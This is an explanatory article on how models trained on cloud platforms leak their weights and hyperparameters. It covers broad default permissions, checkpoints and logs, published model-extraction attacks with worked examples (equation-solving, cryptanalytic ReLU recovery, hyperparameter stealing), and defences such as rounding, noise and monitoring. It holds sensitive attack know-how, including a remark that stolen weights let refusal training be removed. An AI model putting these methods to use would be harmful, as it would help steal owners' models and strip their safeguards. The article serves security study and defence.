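# How Models Trained on Cloud Servers Leak Their Parameters and Training Hyperparameters

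## What a cloud-trained model leaves on the server, and who can reach it

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that a computer adjusts during training. A large language model has billions of them. Few organisations own enough hardware to train a model of that size, so most rent it from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Many also let the provider manage the training and answer users' requests, which is called machine learning as a service. The provider's machines then hold the model and a good deal of information about how its owner trained it.

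Outsiders have obtained such models by downloading stored files and by reconstructing them from the answers they give, as researchers did with services from BigML and Amazon in 2016. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, a survey of model theft by Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), notes that some platforms let customers see the parameters and settings of the models they trained there, while others keep the models secret even from those customers.

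### Parameters and two kinds of hyperparameter

A small neural network with one hidden layer of three units might estimate the price of a house from four facts about it, such as floor area and age. Each unit multiplies the four inputs by its own weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The output combines the three units in a similar way. The hidden layer therefore has 4 × 3 + 3 = 15 parameters and the output has 3 + 1 = 4, and training sets all 19.

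The owner chose the network's shape beforehand. One hidden layer, three units wide: these are architectural hyperparameters. The owner also chose how to train it, and those choices are the training hyperparameters. They include the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), the batch size (how many houses the program looks at before each step) and the regularisation strength, usually written λ. Training looks for the weights that minimise

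L + λJ

where L measures the error on the training data and J grows with the size of the weights. A larger λ gives smaller weights. The finished list of 19 numbers does not include λ, but λ has influenced every number in it.

Papers about attacks often blur this distinction. In *AIRAVATA*, Duddu and Rao (2019) list the "hyperparameters" an attacker must infer as the number of layers, the number of parameters in each and the type of each layer, which all describe the model's shape. A page later they use the same word for λ. Oliynyk and colleagues separate the two kinds in their classification of attacks, but their background section gives the number of layers as an example of a training hyperparameter. Amazon's training service also mixes them. The sample errors in AWS's *Logs for Built-in Algorithms* show a batch size and an input width supplied as the same sort of setting. A claim that someone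 stole a model's hyperparameters may therefore mean only that they found out how many layers it has.

### One fine-tuning job, from upload to endpoint

Suppose a company wants a language model that answers customers in its house style. It fine-tunes an existing model, which means training it a little further, on the company's own examples. It uses SageMaker AI, the machine-learning platform of Amazon Web Services (AWS). Google's equivalent was long called Vertex AI. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Google brought the Vertex AI tools into a new offering in April 2026, and Google's documentation now uses the name Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

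The company first uploads its examples to a bucket, a named container in Amazon's storage service. The training job reads them under an "execution role", Amazon's version of a service account, which is an identity that a program uses to obtain permissions. The default policy, described in AWS's *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles*, lets the role list every bucket, and read, write and delete objects wherever the bucket or object has "sagemaker" in its name. Two teams that share an account and keep the default policy and the usual names can probably read each other's models. AWS calls the default permissions "fairly broad" and gives a narrower policy that limits the role to named buckets.

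When the job starts, the platform creates a record of it. According to AWS's *DescribeTrainingJob*, the reference page for the request that fetches it, the record includes up to 100 hyperparameters with their values, the storage locations of the data, checkpoints and finished model, and the execution role. It can also link to an experiment tracker (a tool that logs the settings and scores of each run) and a model registry. The record contains no weights, but anyone with permission to read it can see the settings the company supplied and where to find everything else. Users can also search AWS training jobs by hyperparameter value.

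Older versions of Amazon's Python software kit for SageMaker also exposed a signing key in clear text in the same record, according to the vulnerability notice *CVE-2026-1777* (2026). Someone who could read the record and write to the job's output folder might have been able to plant files that the next run would execute. Amazon fixed this in later versions.

During training, the program saves checkpoints so that an interrupted job can resume. These are copies of the current parameters, often with the optimiser's internal state and settings. AWS's *Checkpoints in Amazon SageMaker AI* explains that SageMaker copies them to cloud storage while the job is running. Nearly finished weights can therefore be in storage before the job ends. At the end, the platform uploads the final model and a separate output folder, which can also hold weights and gradients, according to AWS's *SageMaker AI environment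 variables and the default paths for training storage locations*. A company that restricts access only to the final model can still leak weights through the checkpoints or the output folder.

Google's managed fine-tuning stores the training examples and the trained weights separately. Its white paper *Adaptation of Large Foundation Models* (2023) describes training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while the base model stays frozen. The examples remain in the customer's own bucket. The adapter's checkpoints go to a bucket in a separate project that Google creates for each customer, and Google deletes the temporary ones within 30 days. Google staff need a valid business justification to access that project, and Google logs the request. For current Gemini models, Google Cloud's *Use checkpoints in Gemini model tuning* describes roughly one checkpoint per pass through the data, up to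 about ten. By default each checkpoint gets its own endpoint, so several partly trained versions of one model may be answering queries at once.

Logs tend to outlast all of this. Anything the training program prints on SageMaker goes to Amazon's logging service, which keeps it indefinitely by default, according to AWS's *CloudWatch Logs for Amazon SageMaker AI*. Amazon's built-in algorithms typically begin by printing the arguments they received, so a model's learning rate can stay in the logs for years after the company deletes the model, and anyone with access to the logs can read it.

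The finished model then goes into a registry, a catalogue of model versions. SageMaker's registry stores the model files with their metadata. AWS (2021) says many customers use different accounts to train, register and deploy models. Identities in several accounts then handle the same weights. According to AWS, other accounts can see a registry entry only if its owner attaches a policy that permits it.

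Finally, the company deploys the model to an endpoint, the address of its prediction API, where users send inputs and receive outputs. A caller needs very few permissions. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI access control with IAM* gives the example of an identity that can request predictions but cannot control the endpoint. The program that serves the model needs more permissions because it has to load the weights. On Google's platform, it runs by default under a service account that can read the model's files. Google Cloud advises against relying on that account for anything else. Training code runs under a different default identity.

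Default permissions matter a great deal in this chain because one identity often has access to most of it. AWS offers a ready-made policy that lets job roles read data, track experiments, publish models and write logs. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had found the default permissions of a service identity in Google's Vertex AI excessive. An attacker who compromised an AI agent on the platform could use them to reach sensitive data.

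### Where an attacker may stand

The same model looks very different from different positions on or around the platform.

- A paying user of the API sees inputs and outputs, which researchers call black-box access. Duddu and Rao add that such a user can also time the replies.
- A fellow tenant is another customer whose work runs on the same platform. If the two share hardware, the tenant may pick up a side channel, meaning information revealed by how a computation runs, such as its timing or its traces in a processor's cache. If the platform separates its customers badly, the tenant may reach the files themselves.
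- The holder of a stolen credential can do whatever the identity behind it could do. With an execution role like the one above, stealing the weights is an ordinary download. The 2026 breach at Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models, began from stolen credentials.
- The cloud operator runs the machines and can in principle read their disks and memory. Google's requirement of a justification and a log entry restrains its staff, but it does not make reading impossible.
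- An insider, at the model's owner or at its host, already has permission and misuses it.

An owner can hope to shut out four of these. The paying user is harder to shut out because models "are supposed to reveal some information to the users", according to *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (2020).

Oliynyk and colleagues point out that someone who holds a complete model may still have to work out its training hyperparameters. The known method for finding λ starts from the weights, so an attacker with only API access has to recover the weights first.

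### Exact recovery, partial recovery and functional copies

Exact recovery means that the attacker holds the same numbers as the owner. A downloaded checkpoint provides them immediately. A model's answers alone can't, even for the house-price network, because swapping two hidden units along with all their weights leaves every estimate unchanged, so no query can reveal the original order. *SNIFF* (2020), drawing on a classification in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski and colleagues, 2019), therefore distinguishes "exact" from "functionally equivalent" extraction. Exact extraction yields the same architecture and weights. Functionally equivalent extraction yields a copy Ô of the original O such that Ô(x) = O(x) for every input x, and the difference would rarely matter to an attacker.

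Partial recovery yields one correct piece of the original, such as a single layer, the width of a layer or the value of λ. How useful this is depends on which piece is recovered.

An attacker can make a functional copy of a model by collecting its answers and training a new model on them, without obtaining any of the original's parameters. When a model's owner uses this technique to make a smaller version, it is called distillation. Researchers judge functional copies by accuracy (how often the copy is right) or by fidelity (how often it agrees with the original, mistakes included). A copy can be as accurate as the original but still disagree with it often. Two models that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of inputs if they make their errors on different ones.

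High fidelity is hard to reach by retraining. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an experiment in which the attacker had the complete training data and all the hyperparameters, yet the best replica agreed with the original only 93.4% of the time because training involves randomness. The figure will differ for other models, but it is a good reason not to treat leaked hyperparameters as equivalent to leaked weights.

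### Why a leak matters, and when it hardly does

The most obvious loss is money. *Inference Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes a cloud model as a business asset that is expensive to build. Anyone with a copy can use it without fees or daily caps, and a good functional copy may work as well for this as the original.

Weights also make other attacks easier. An attacker who has them can calculate how small changes to an input affect the output, and use this to construct adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. The attacker can develop these on a copy of the model and then use them against the original. Oliynyk and colleagues cite work in which examples built on a stolen copy fooled the target model at a high rate.

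An attacker who has the weights can also use membership inference to test whether a particular record was in the training data. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained on records of people with cancer, where confirming that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. An attacker can also try this through the API, but with the weights they pay no query fees and the provider can't see the attempt.

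For language models, another concern is the loss of safeguards, which probably matters most to people outside the company. A provider's filters and account bans work only on its own servers, so they don't affect a copy running elsewhere. The copy is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but whoever has the weights can train that behavior away, and the provider can't recall the copy.

Training hyperparameters are worth stealing because finding good ones takes many training runs. Trying every combination of four learning rates, three batch sizes and five values of λ takes 60 runs, and someone who learns the best combination can skip all but one. Oliynyk and colleagues describe Amazon and Microsoft services that let customers either supply their own hyperparameters or pay more and wait longer for the service to search for them. The service did not disclose the values it found. Good settings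 for one task can be poor for another, so they are worth most to a competitor with similar data and a similar model.

A thief who copies a model's weights from a rented server gains nothing if the developer has already published them. For a company that fine-tunes such a model, the parts worth protecting are the adapter and the examples used to train it. A competitor could cheaply rebuild something close to the adapter if those examples came from a public manual. If they came from customers' letters, a leak could expose private information, even if nobody else wants the model.

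## Solving for parameters through a prediction service: BigML and Amazon, 2016

A prediction API often returns a confidence score with its answer. A service that screens loan applications might return "approve" with a confidence of 0.953, the probability that the model assigns to that answer. In 2016 the machine-learning services of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned such scores, BigML to five decimal places and Amazon to 16 significant digits. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used these scores to work out the models' parameters with only the access that a paying customer has.

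### Logistic models

The easiest target is logistic regression, a model for yes-or-no questions that every one of these services offered. It multiplies each of d inputs by a weight, adds a constant b (the bias), and converts the total into a probability p between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Anyone who knows p can reverse the conversion:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The attacker chose x and the service returned p, so the only unknowns were the d weights and the bias. Each query gives one linear equation, so d + 1 queries are enough to solve for them, as long as none of the equations follows from the others.

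An attacker can recover a logistic regression model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, and a bias, b, in three queries. The input (0, 0) returns 0.731. Since both inputs are zero, b = log(0.731/0.269) = 1. The input (1, 0) returns 0.953, which the same formula converts to 3, so w₁ + b = 3 and w₁ = 2. The input (0, 1) returns 0.5, which converts to 0, so w₂ + b = 0 and w₂ = −1.

The number of queries needed to copy a logistic model depends on its number of inputs, d, and not on the amount of training data. A model with 50 inputs takes 51 queries, even if it was trained on a million records. Tramèr and colleagues trained logistic models on several public data sets and copied each one with d + 1 queries, 41 on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The researchers estimated that such a copy would cost less than ten cents on Google's platform.

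A model with several classes returns a probability for each, so one query yields several equations. These are no longer linear, but an ordinary training program can solve them numerically by searching for weights that reproduce the model's answers. For a small neural network with 2,225 parameters, this approach used 11,125 queries to produce a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. The copy may not have the same weights, however, because different weights can behave almost identically.

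Even an approximate solution for a model's parameters can be harmful. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to make an approximate copy of a face-recognition model with 412,160 parameters. With the copy, they could reconstruct the faces of all 40 people in the training data. An earlier method needed about 20 times as many queries to do this through the API.

### Decision trees

A decision tree runs an input through a series of tests, such as whether an applicant's income is above some threshold, until it reaches a leaf, an endpoint with one label and one confidence. The confidence is constant within a leaf and jumps between leaves, so there is no equation to solve.

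The confidence returned with a decision tree's prediction identifies the leaf that the input reached. If one leaf returns "approve, 0.91342" and another "approve, 0.87716", the attacker can tell them apart. The path-finding method starts from a random input and changes one feature at a time. For a numerical feature such as age, the attacker tries the two extremes. If the two inputs reach different leaves, there is a threshold between them, which the attacker finds by repeatedly halving the interval. For a categorical feature, the attacker tries each category. These tests reveal all the conditions for staying in the first leaf, and any input that reached another leaf becomes the starting point for exploring that one.

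BigML also accepted queries with missing features. The tree stopped at the first node that tested a missing feature and returned the label and confidence stored there. An attacker could therefore send an empty query, fill in features one by one to find which one the first node tested, and work down the tree from there. On a tree with 318 leaves, this reduced the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609.

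### Tests on the two services

Tramèr and colleagues ran the attacks on the live services, though only against models they had trained in their own accounts. On BigML they offered a credit-scoring tree with 26 leaves as a paid model and copied it from a second account.

Amazon's models were harder to extract because the service transformed the inputs first. By default, it sorted the values of each numerical feature into bins and gave every bin its own weight. The researchers found the edges of the bins by varying a feature until the output jumped, and then solved the equations as before. The edges also reveal information about the training data, because Amazon placed them so that each bin held an equal share of the training records.

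| Service | Model | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigML | Decision tree, credit scoring | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree, survey on steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression, handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression, income | 1,485 | 149 seconds |

All four copies matched their originals on 100% of the inputs tested. Waiting for replies took up most of the copying time. Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction, so copying the income model cost 15 cents. Someone who has a model's weights can then estimate its regularisation strength λ, as other researchers did with Amazon's service in 2018.

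*Hype or Reality?* (atakancetinsoy, 2016), a post on BigML's blog, replied that BigML's customers could already download their own models and that none of them were charging others for predictions. That is a fair point about the damage in 2016, at least for BigML, but Amazon's customers could not download their models. The post also argued that an owner could make copying prohibitively expensive by charging more per prediction. This seems wrong, because the credit tree takes 1,150 queries to copy at any price. Anyone who expects to need more predictions than that saves money by copying it, and saves more when the price is higher.

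### Rounding the confidence, or withholding it

An obvious defence is to return fewer digits. If the service in the two-weight example rounds to two decimals, the attacker reads 0.73, 0.95 and 0.50 and calculates b = 0.995, w₁ = 1.95 and w₂ = −0.995. Those weights are slightly off, but the copy would give nearly every input the right label. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests on models with several classes, rounding to four or five decimals made no difference. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one that used only labels.

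Rounding protects decision trees better, because leaves with different confidences can end up with the same rounded value. Rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack on most of the trees that predicted a label. It did not protect trees that predict a number, such as a price, because the prediction itself identifies the leaf.

The service can also return the label without the confidence. The attacker then has to look for inputs where the label flips. In the example, it flips along the line 2x₁ − x₂ + 1 = 0. Weights of 4 and −2 with a bias of 2 give the same line, so the attacker can't recover the scale of the weights from labels alone. Finding the line is still possible, and it is enough to reproduce every label.

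For the yes-or-no models, an older method that searches for points on this line needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as equation-solving. Tramèr and colleagues also tried retraining a copy in rounds, each time querying the inputs the current copy classified with the least confidence. This method reached 99% agreement with 827 queries. Copying neural networks took 108,200 queries to reach 99.16% agreement on test data, which would have cost about $11 at Amazon's price. Withholding confidence scores is probably worth doing if customers don't use them, but it won't keep a small model secret.

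### Exact recovery of ReLU networks

The neural-network copies made in 2016 were approximations. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) used ideas from code-breaking to recover the weights themselves to many decimal places.

Their method works on networks of ReLU (rectified linear) units, a common choice for the nonlinear step in a network. A ReLU leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so each unit is on for some inputs and off for others. As long as no unit switches between on and off, the whole network is a linear function. If the attacker moves along a straight line through the space of inputs and plots the output, the graph is made of straight segments with a kink wherever a unit switches.

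Suppose one unit has the weights 2 and −1 and the bias 1, as in the earlier example, and the output layer multiplies its result by 3. The attacker follows a line until the slope changes, finds a kink at (0, 1), where the unit's total is 2·0 − 1·1 + 1 = 0, and measures the slope in each input direction on both sides of it. The other units contribute equally to both sides, so subtracting one side from the other leaves only this unit's contribution, which is 3 × 2 = 6 in the first direction and 3 × (−1) = −3 in the second. These are the unit's weights times a constant the attacker doesn't know. The bias follows from the position of the kink, because the total there must be zero.

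The size of the constant doesn't matter, since a network with weights 6 and −3 and an output weight of 1 computes the same function if the bias is scaled to match. The sign matters because a copy with the wrong sign would switch the unit on where it should be off. The attacker doesn't know which side of the kink is the "on" side and might equally have measured −6 and 3.

After recovering the first layer, the attacker can calculate its output for any input and repeat the attack on the second. Deeper layers are harder to recover because the attacker can't set their inputs freely. At any given point, about half the units in the previous layer are also off, which hides the weights attached to them, so the attacker has to combine partial results from many kinks. Small errors also grow from layer to layer. In Carlini and colleagues' work, an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in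 the second, which could make the third impossible to recover. They added a step that doubles the number of correct digits in each layer before moving to the next.

The largest network recovered had 100,480 parameters and a single hidden layer of 128 units. Recovering it took about three million queries and less than an hour, and no weight was off by more than about 1.4 billionths. At Amazon's 2016 price, the queries would have cost around $300. The deepest network recovered had three hidden layers but only 1,110 parameters.

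They assumed conditions that favor the attacker: the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any numbers as input and sees the full output, and the service calculates in 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits.

### Deeper networks

Carlini and colleagues generally had to find the signs by trying every combination, and a layer of 256 units has 2²⁵⁶ combinations. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) found a much faster method in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. At a kink, they nudge the input to change one unit's total as much as possible, first in one direction and then in the other. The change in that unit reaches the output only if the nudge turns the unit on. A single comparison of the two directions can mislead, so they repeat it at 200 kinks.

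They tried this on a 1.25-million-parameter image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units, and estimated that finding the signs would take about 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. They recovered only the signs and assumed that the attacker already had the rest of each weight.

That was a big assumption, because Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) report in *Navigating the Deep* that the existing method for finding the weights up to sign failed in practice beyond the third layer. Sometimes the kinks didn't contain enough information to determine all of a unit's weights, and sometimes the method mistook a kink from a deeper layer for one in the layer under attack. Liu and colleagues addressed both problems and recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers, using queries alone. But each of those layers had just eight units, and the copies were accurate to within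 0.036% on 73% of the input space. The larger of these networks had about 25,000 parameters, nearly all in the first layer.

### Recovery from labels alone

Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2020 that returning only labels would "easily break" their attack. That defense did work against it, but *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) describes a new attack that needs only labels and takes several hours on one processor core for a network of 100,000 parameters.

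An attacker who sees only labels can't measure slopes, but can still find the boundary where the label changes. In a ReLU network, this boundary consists of flat pieces and bends where a unit switches on or off. The attacker can learn something about that unit's weights from each bend, and with enough bends from the same unit can recover all of its weights, up to sign.

The sign was again the difficult part. The 2024 method needed a number of steps that grows exponentially. A 2025 method needed far fewer, but its tests on trained networks relied on reading internal values that a real attacker can't see. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) points out that a single unit that is almost always on can stop the attack, because it hardly ever produces a bend. The paper proposes working out that unit's weights from its effect on the next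 layer.

A year later, the same researchers completed the whole attack on trained networks with several hidden layers. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) recovered networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units, or roughly 14,000 parameters. They found every unit except those that are never or almost never on. They recovered the signs from the bends they had already collected. On the side where a unit is on, its weights help set the direction of the boundary, so the weights and that direction tend to line up more closely there.

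The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of 100,000 inputs made of random numbers. Agreement on real images could be higher or lower.

Other recent results are less impressive. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) reports an attack that had access to information from inside the network, including its hidden values and parameters, but its copies of two image classifiers agreed with the originals only 56% and 58% of the time.

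Some services return probabilities for only the few most likely classes. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) shows that this can be enough to fully recover the parameters of a PReLU network. PReLU is a variant of ReLU that multiplies negative totals by a learned number instead of setting them to zero.

| Work | What the attacker sees | Largest or deepest network | What the attack recovered |
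|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Full output | 1 hidden layer of 128 units | All weights |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | Full output | 8 hidden layers of 256 units | Signs only |
| Liu and colleagues | Full output | 8 hidden layers of 8 units | Almost all weights |
| Ito and colleagues | Labels | 6 hidden layers of 16 units | All units except those almost never on |

### Added noise and query monitoring

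Carlini and colleagues also said that added noise would break their attack, but they didn't test it. A rough calculation supports this. To measure a slope, the attacker changes an input slightly and divides the change in the output by the size of the step. If the step is 0.0001 and the service adds random noise of about 0.001 to each answer, the slope can easily be off by 10, and the slopes in the example above were only 6 and −3. The attacker can average repeated answers, but it takes a million repeats to make the noise a thousand times smaller.

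Rounding is a weaker defence than noise here because a rounded answer still changes at an exact point, which an attacker can find by repeatedly halving the interval, much as the labels-only attacks do. Noise blurs that point. A customer would rarely care whether a confidence is 0.953 or 0.954, so noise looks like a practical defence against exact recovery. It would do much less against someone who only wants a functional copy and can train on slightly noisy answers. Labels-only output was on the same list of defences in 2020, so noise deserves some caution until someone has tried hard to get around it.

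The third defence on the list was to detect an attack in progress. atakancetinsoy claimed that BigML could "easily detect and throttle" a systematic search, but gave no test results. How well this works probably depends on the model. Recovering a ReLU network takes huge numbers of almost identical queries, which should look odd in a log. A logistic model with 40 inputs takes 41 queries, and the attacker can use ordinary customer records for them, so it seems unlikely that any monitor would detect the attack.

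### Why large language models are still out of reach

No published attack has recovered all the weights of a large language model from its answers, and there are several reasons to think that the methods above won't do it soon.

Precision is one obstacle. The attacks need about 16 significant digits, but language models usually run in 16-bit arithmetic or less, which keeps about three. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) notes that the existing techniques depend on recovering each layer very accurately. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (November 2026) still described these techniques as inapplicable to its own image networks, which are larger than the ones in the table and use 16-bit arithmetic.

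The inputs are another obstacle. The attacks change an input by a tiny amount and measure the effect on the output, but a language model takes text, and one word can't be changed into another in tiny steps. Canales-Martínez and colleagues listed this as an open problem, along with transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer multiplies together quantities calculated from the input, so its output doesn't consist of straight segments. Many transformers also replace ReLU with smooth functions, which have no kinks.

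Researchers are gradually removing some of these restrictions. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) deals with image networks whose architecture the attacker doesn't know, and cites a CRYPTO 2026 paper on "non-linear activations". Relying on smooth functions as a defence would be unwise.

Model size may be the most lasting obstacle to extracting parameters. Carlini and colleagues used about 30 queries per parameter. At that rate, a model with 100 billion parameters would take three trillion queries, even ignoring the errors that build up from layer to layer. The final layer of a language model is a much easier target because it is linear, and in 2024 researchers recovered it from some of OpenAI's models.

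## Working out training hyperparameters from a finished model: Amazon Machine Learning, 2018

Customers of Amazon Machine Learning could set the regularisation strength λ themselves or pay more for a search whose result stayed secret. Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, showed that a customer can calculate λ from the finished weights. They ran the search on a small sample, calculated the λ it had chosen, and got nearly the same accuracy as a full search for less than a sixth of the price.

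### Setting the slope to zero

Training minimises L(w) + λJ(w), the error on the training data plus λ times a penalty on large weights. At the minimum, the slope is zero in every direction, since otherwise a small step downhill would give a lower value. The list of slopes, one for each weight, is called the gradient and written ∇. So the finished weights satisfy

∇L(w) + λ∇J(w) = 0

An attacker who has the weights, the training data and the algorithm can calculate both gradients, which leaves λ as the only unknown.

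Ridge regression is a simple case. It predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results, and its penalty is the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a model has one weight and two training examples: an input of 1 with a target of 1, and an input of 2 with a target of 3. Training minimises

(1 − w)² + (3 − 2w)² + λw²

The slope is 10w − 14 + 2λw, and setting it to zero gives w = 7/(5 + λ). Without a penalty the weight would be 1.4. A customer who receives a weight of 0.875 calculates that 5 + λ = 7/0.875 = 8, so λ = 3.

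A model with 50 weights gives 50 such equations, still with one unknown. If training ended exactly at the minimum, they all give the same λ. Training programs usually stop slightly short of it, so the answers differ a little, and Wang and Gong combine them by least squares. This method picks the λ that brings the left-hand sides of the equations as close to zero as possible, measured by the sum of their squares. If a is the gradient of J and b is the gradient of L, the result is

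λ = −(a·b)/(a·a)

The formula averages the separate estimates of λ, and in ridge regression each estimate counts in proportion to the square of the model weight it came from. If a weight of 2 gives λ = 3.0 and a weight of 0.1 gives λ = 3.4, the combined estimate is 3.001. Small weights should count less because a tiny error in one can cause a large error in its estimate of λ.

The same calculation works for many other models. Elastic net regression, for example, has two penalties, each with its own λ, and least squares finds both values. Lasso regression penalises the absolute size of each weight, |w|, which has no definite slope at zero, so the attacker leaves out any weights that are exactly zero.

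Wang and Gong used a laptop to test seven values of λ, from 0.001 to 1,000, on six public data sets. For the regression methods, the estimates were within 0.01% of the true value. They were most accurate for ridge regression, because a formula gives its exact minimum. The errors were larger for logistic regression, support vector machines (another common type of classifier) and small neural networks, but the estimates were still close.

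### What the attacker has to know

The calculation needs the training data, which the customer who uploaded it has but an outsider usually doesn't. Errors in an attacker's copy of the data cause errors in the calculated hyperparameter. An attacker who thought the second target in the example was 2.9 instead of 3 would calculate λ = 2.77 from the same weight. Someone who has only similar data, such as data from another hospital or bank, could be much further off.

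The attacker also needs to know which algorithm trained the model. Logistic regression with one value of λ and a support vector machine with another could produce identical weights from the same data, and the attacker couldn't tell from the weights which was used. Wang and Gong accept that their attack fails in this case. Learning the algorithm wasn't much of an obstacle in 2018, because Amazon and Microsoft told customers which algorithms they used.

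The weights are the easiest part to get, because a customer who can't download them can extract them with the equation-solving method of 2016. Any error in the extracted weights carries over to λ, but Wang and Gong still found λ accurately when they combined the two attacks on two small data sets. Someone who can read the training run's logs may find λ there and not need to calculate it.

### The test on Amazon's service

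Wang and Gong used a public data set of 45,210 bank records, half for training and half for testing, and trained logistic regression models on Amazon's service in three ways.

| Method | Data used to choose λ | Data used for the final model | Cost | Relative loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | All | All | $1.02 | None (baseline) |
| Sample only | 15% | 15% | $0.15 | 5.1% |
| Sample, then retrain | 3% | All | $0.16 | 0.92% |

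In the third method, the customer pays for a search on a sample of about 680 records, then sends the resulting model 200 queries, which cost two cents. The customer works out the weights from the answers and λ from the weights, then uses that λ in a single training run on all the data. If a search on all the data produced a model that was right 90% of the time, this model would be right about 89.2% of the time, and one trained only on the sample would be right about 85.4% of the time.

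This works because a good λ for a small sample is usually close to a good λ for the whole data set, and most models still perform well when λ is slightly off. The weights depend more on having all the records. A model trained only on a sample performs worse because the sample affects both its λ and its weights.

The experiment is limited as an example of theft because the value of λ came from SigOpt, a separate tuning service that worked with Amazon's platform, rather than from Amazon's own search. Wang and Gong also judged this run by the final model's accuracy, not by the error in λ.

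A customer with 680 records could also save the money by searching for λ on a laptop in seconds, without paying Amazon or stealing anything. Wang and Gong reply that some customers lack the expertise, and that for very large data sets even a 1% sample may be too big to process locally. The savings grow with the data, because the computation needed for a search rises faster than the number of records. In one of their simulations, searching on 1% of the bank data and retraining on all of it took about a fifteenth of the computation of a full search, with almost no loss of accuracy.

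The attack mainly harms the platform, which loses 86 cents in revenue on a model of this size. It does little to expose one company's hyperparameters to another, unless the other company also has the training data. A competitor with both the data and the weights already has nearly everything of value, and would mostly gain a good starting point for training the next version.

### Rounding the weights

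A platform that releases a model's weights can round them first. In the one-weight example, rounding 0.875 to 0.9 changes the attacker's estimate from 3 to 7/0.9 − 5 = 2.78, an error of about 7%. The model's predictions change by only about 3%.

Rounding distorts the estimate of λ more when the weight is small. With λ = 95, the weight would be 0.07, and an attacker who received it rounded to 0.1 would calculate λ = 65.

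Wang and Gong found that rounding to one decimal place as a defence changed the test performance of every model by less than 2%. How well rounding protects λ depends on the penalty. On a diabetes data set, it multiplied the attacker's error by 10¹¹ for ridge regression but only by 100 for lasso. The increase for ridge regression is less impressive than it sounds, because the error was almost zero before rounding. Lasso got very little protection, as the attacker's error stayed below about 0.1% on all three data sets.

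In the example, if the penalty is λ|w| instead of λw², the slope for a positive weight is 10w − 14 + λ. Setting it to zero gives λ = 14 − 10w, so an error of 0.025 in the weight shifts λ by 0.25, whatever the weight's size. With the squared penalty, λ = 7/w − 5, and the same error shifts λ more when the weight is smaller. Trained models often have many small weights, so rounding makes λ much harder to recover under a squared penalty.

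The choice of L matters too. On another data set, rounding to one decimal multiplied the error by 10⁵ for logistic regression and by 10⁶ for one kind of support vector machine, but only by 100 for a second kind that measures its training error differently.

Wang and Gong conclude that squared penalties are the safer choice. Safety seems a weak reason to prefer them, since people often choose lasso because it sets many weights to exactly zero, which ridge regression, with its squared penalty, doesn't do.

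Rounding also does little to stop customers from saving money, because a somewhat inaccurate estimate of λ is often good enough for training. When Wang and Gong repeated one of their simulations with weights rounded to one decimal, a customer who searched on 10% of the data and retrained on all of it lost only about 0.1% in accuracy and used a sixth of the computation.

### Settings that the minimum does not reveal

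λ can be calculated because it is part of the quantity that training minimises. The learning rate only affects how training gets to the minimum. In the example with λ = 3, each training step changes the weight by the learning rate times the slope, which is 16w − 14. Starting from zero with a learning rate of 0.05, the weight goes to 0.7, then 0.84, then 0.868, and on towards 0.875. With a learning rate of 0.01 it takes longer but ends up at the same place. Nobody can tell from a weight of 0.875 which learning rate produced it.

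If training stops early, the learning rate affects the final weight, but different combinations of learning rate and step count can produce the same weight. Ten steps at a learning rate of 0.01 end at about 0.722, and so do five steps at 0.0184. An attacker who mistook 0.722 for the minimum would calculate λ as 4.70 instead of 3.

A large neural network's loss has many minima, and the one that training approaches depends partly on the learning rate, the batch size and the optimiser (the rule that uses gradients to update the weights). These settings may therefore leave statistical traces in the finished network. No known formula recovers the settings from the weights, but an attacker can train many networks with known settings, then train a classifier to recognise the differences.

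Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, inferred training hyperparameters from the weights of 16,000 small image networks. Their classifiers identified the optimiser, the method used to set the starting weights and the data set with fairly high accuracy, but did poorly on batch size. Basic statistics for each layer, such as the average and spread of its weights, were often nearly as informative as the full list of weights. Most of the evidence about the optimiser was in the constants added in the early layers. A sample of 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of a typical network, was enough to identify several settings.

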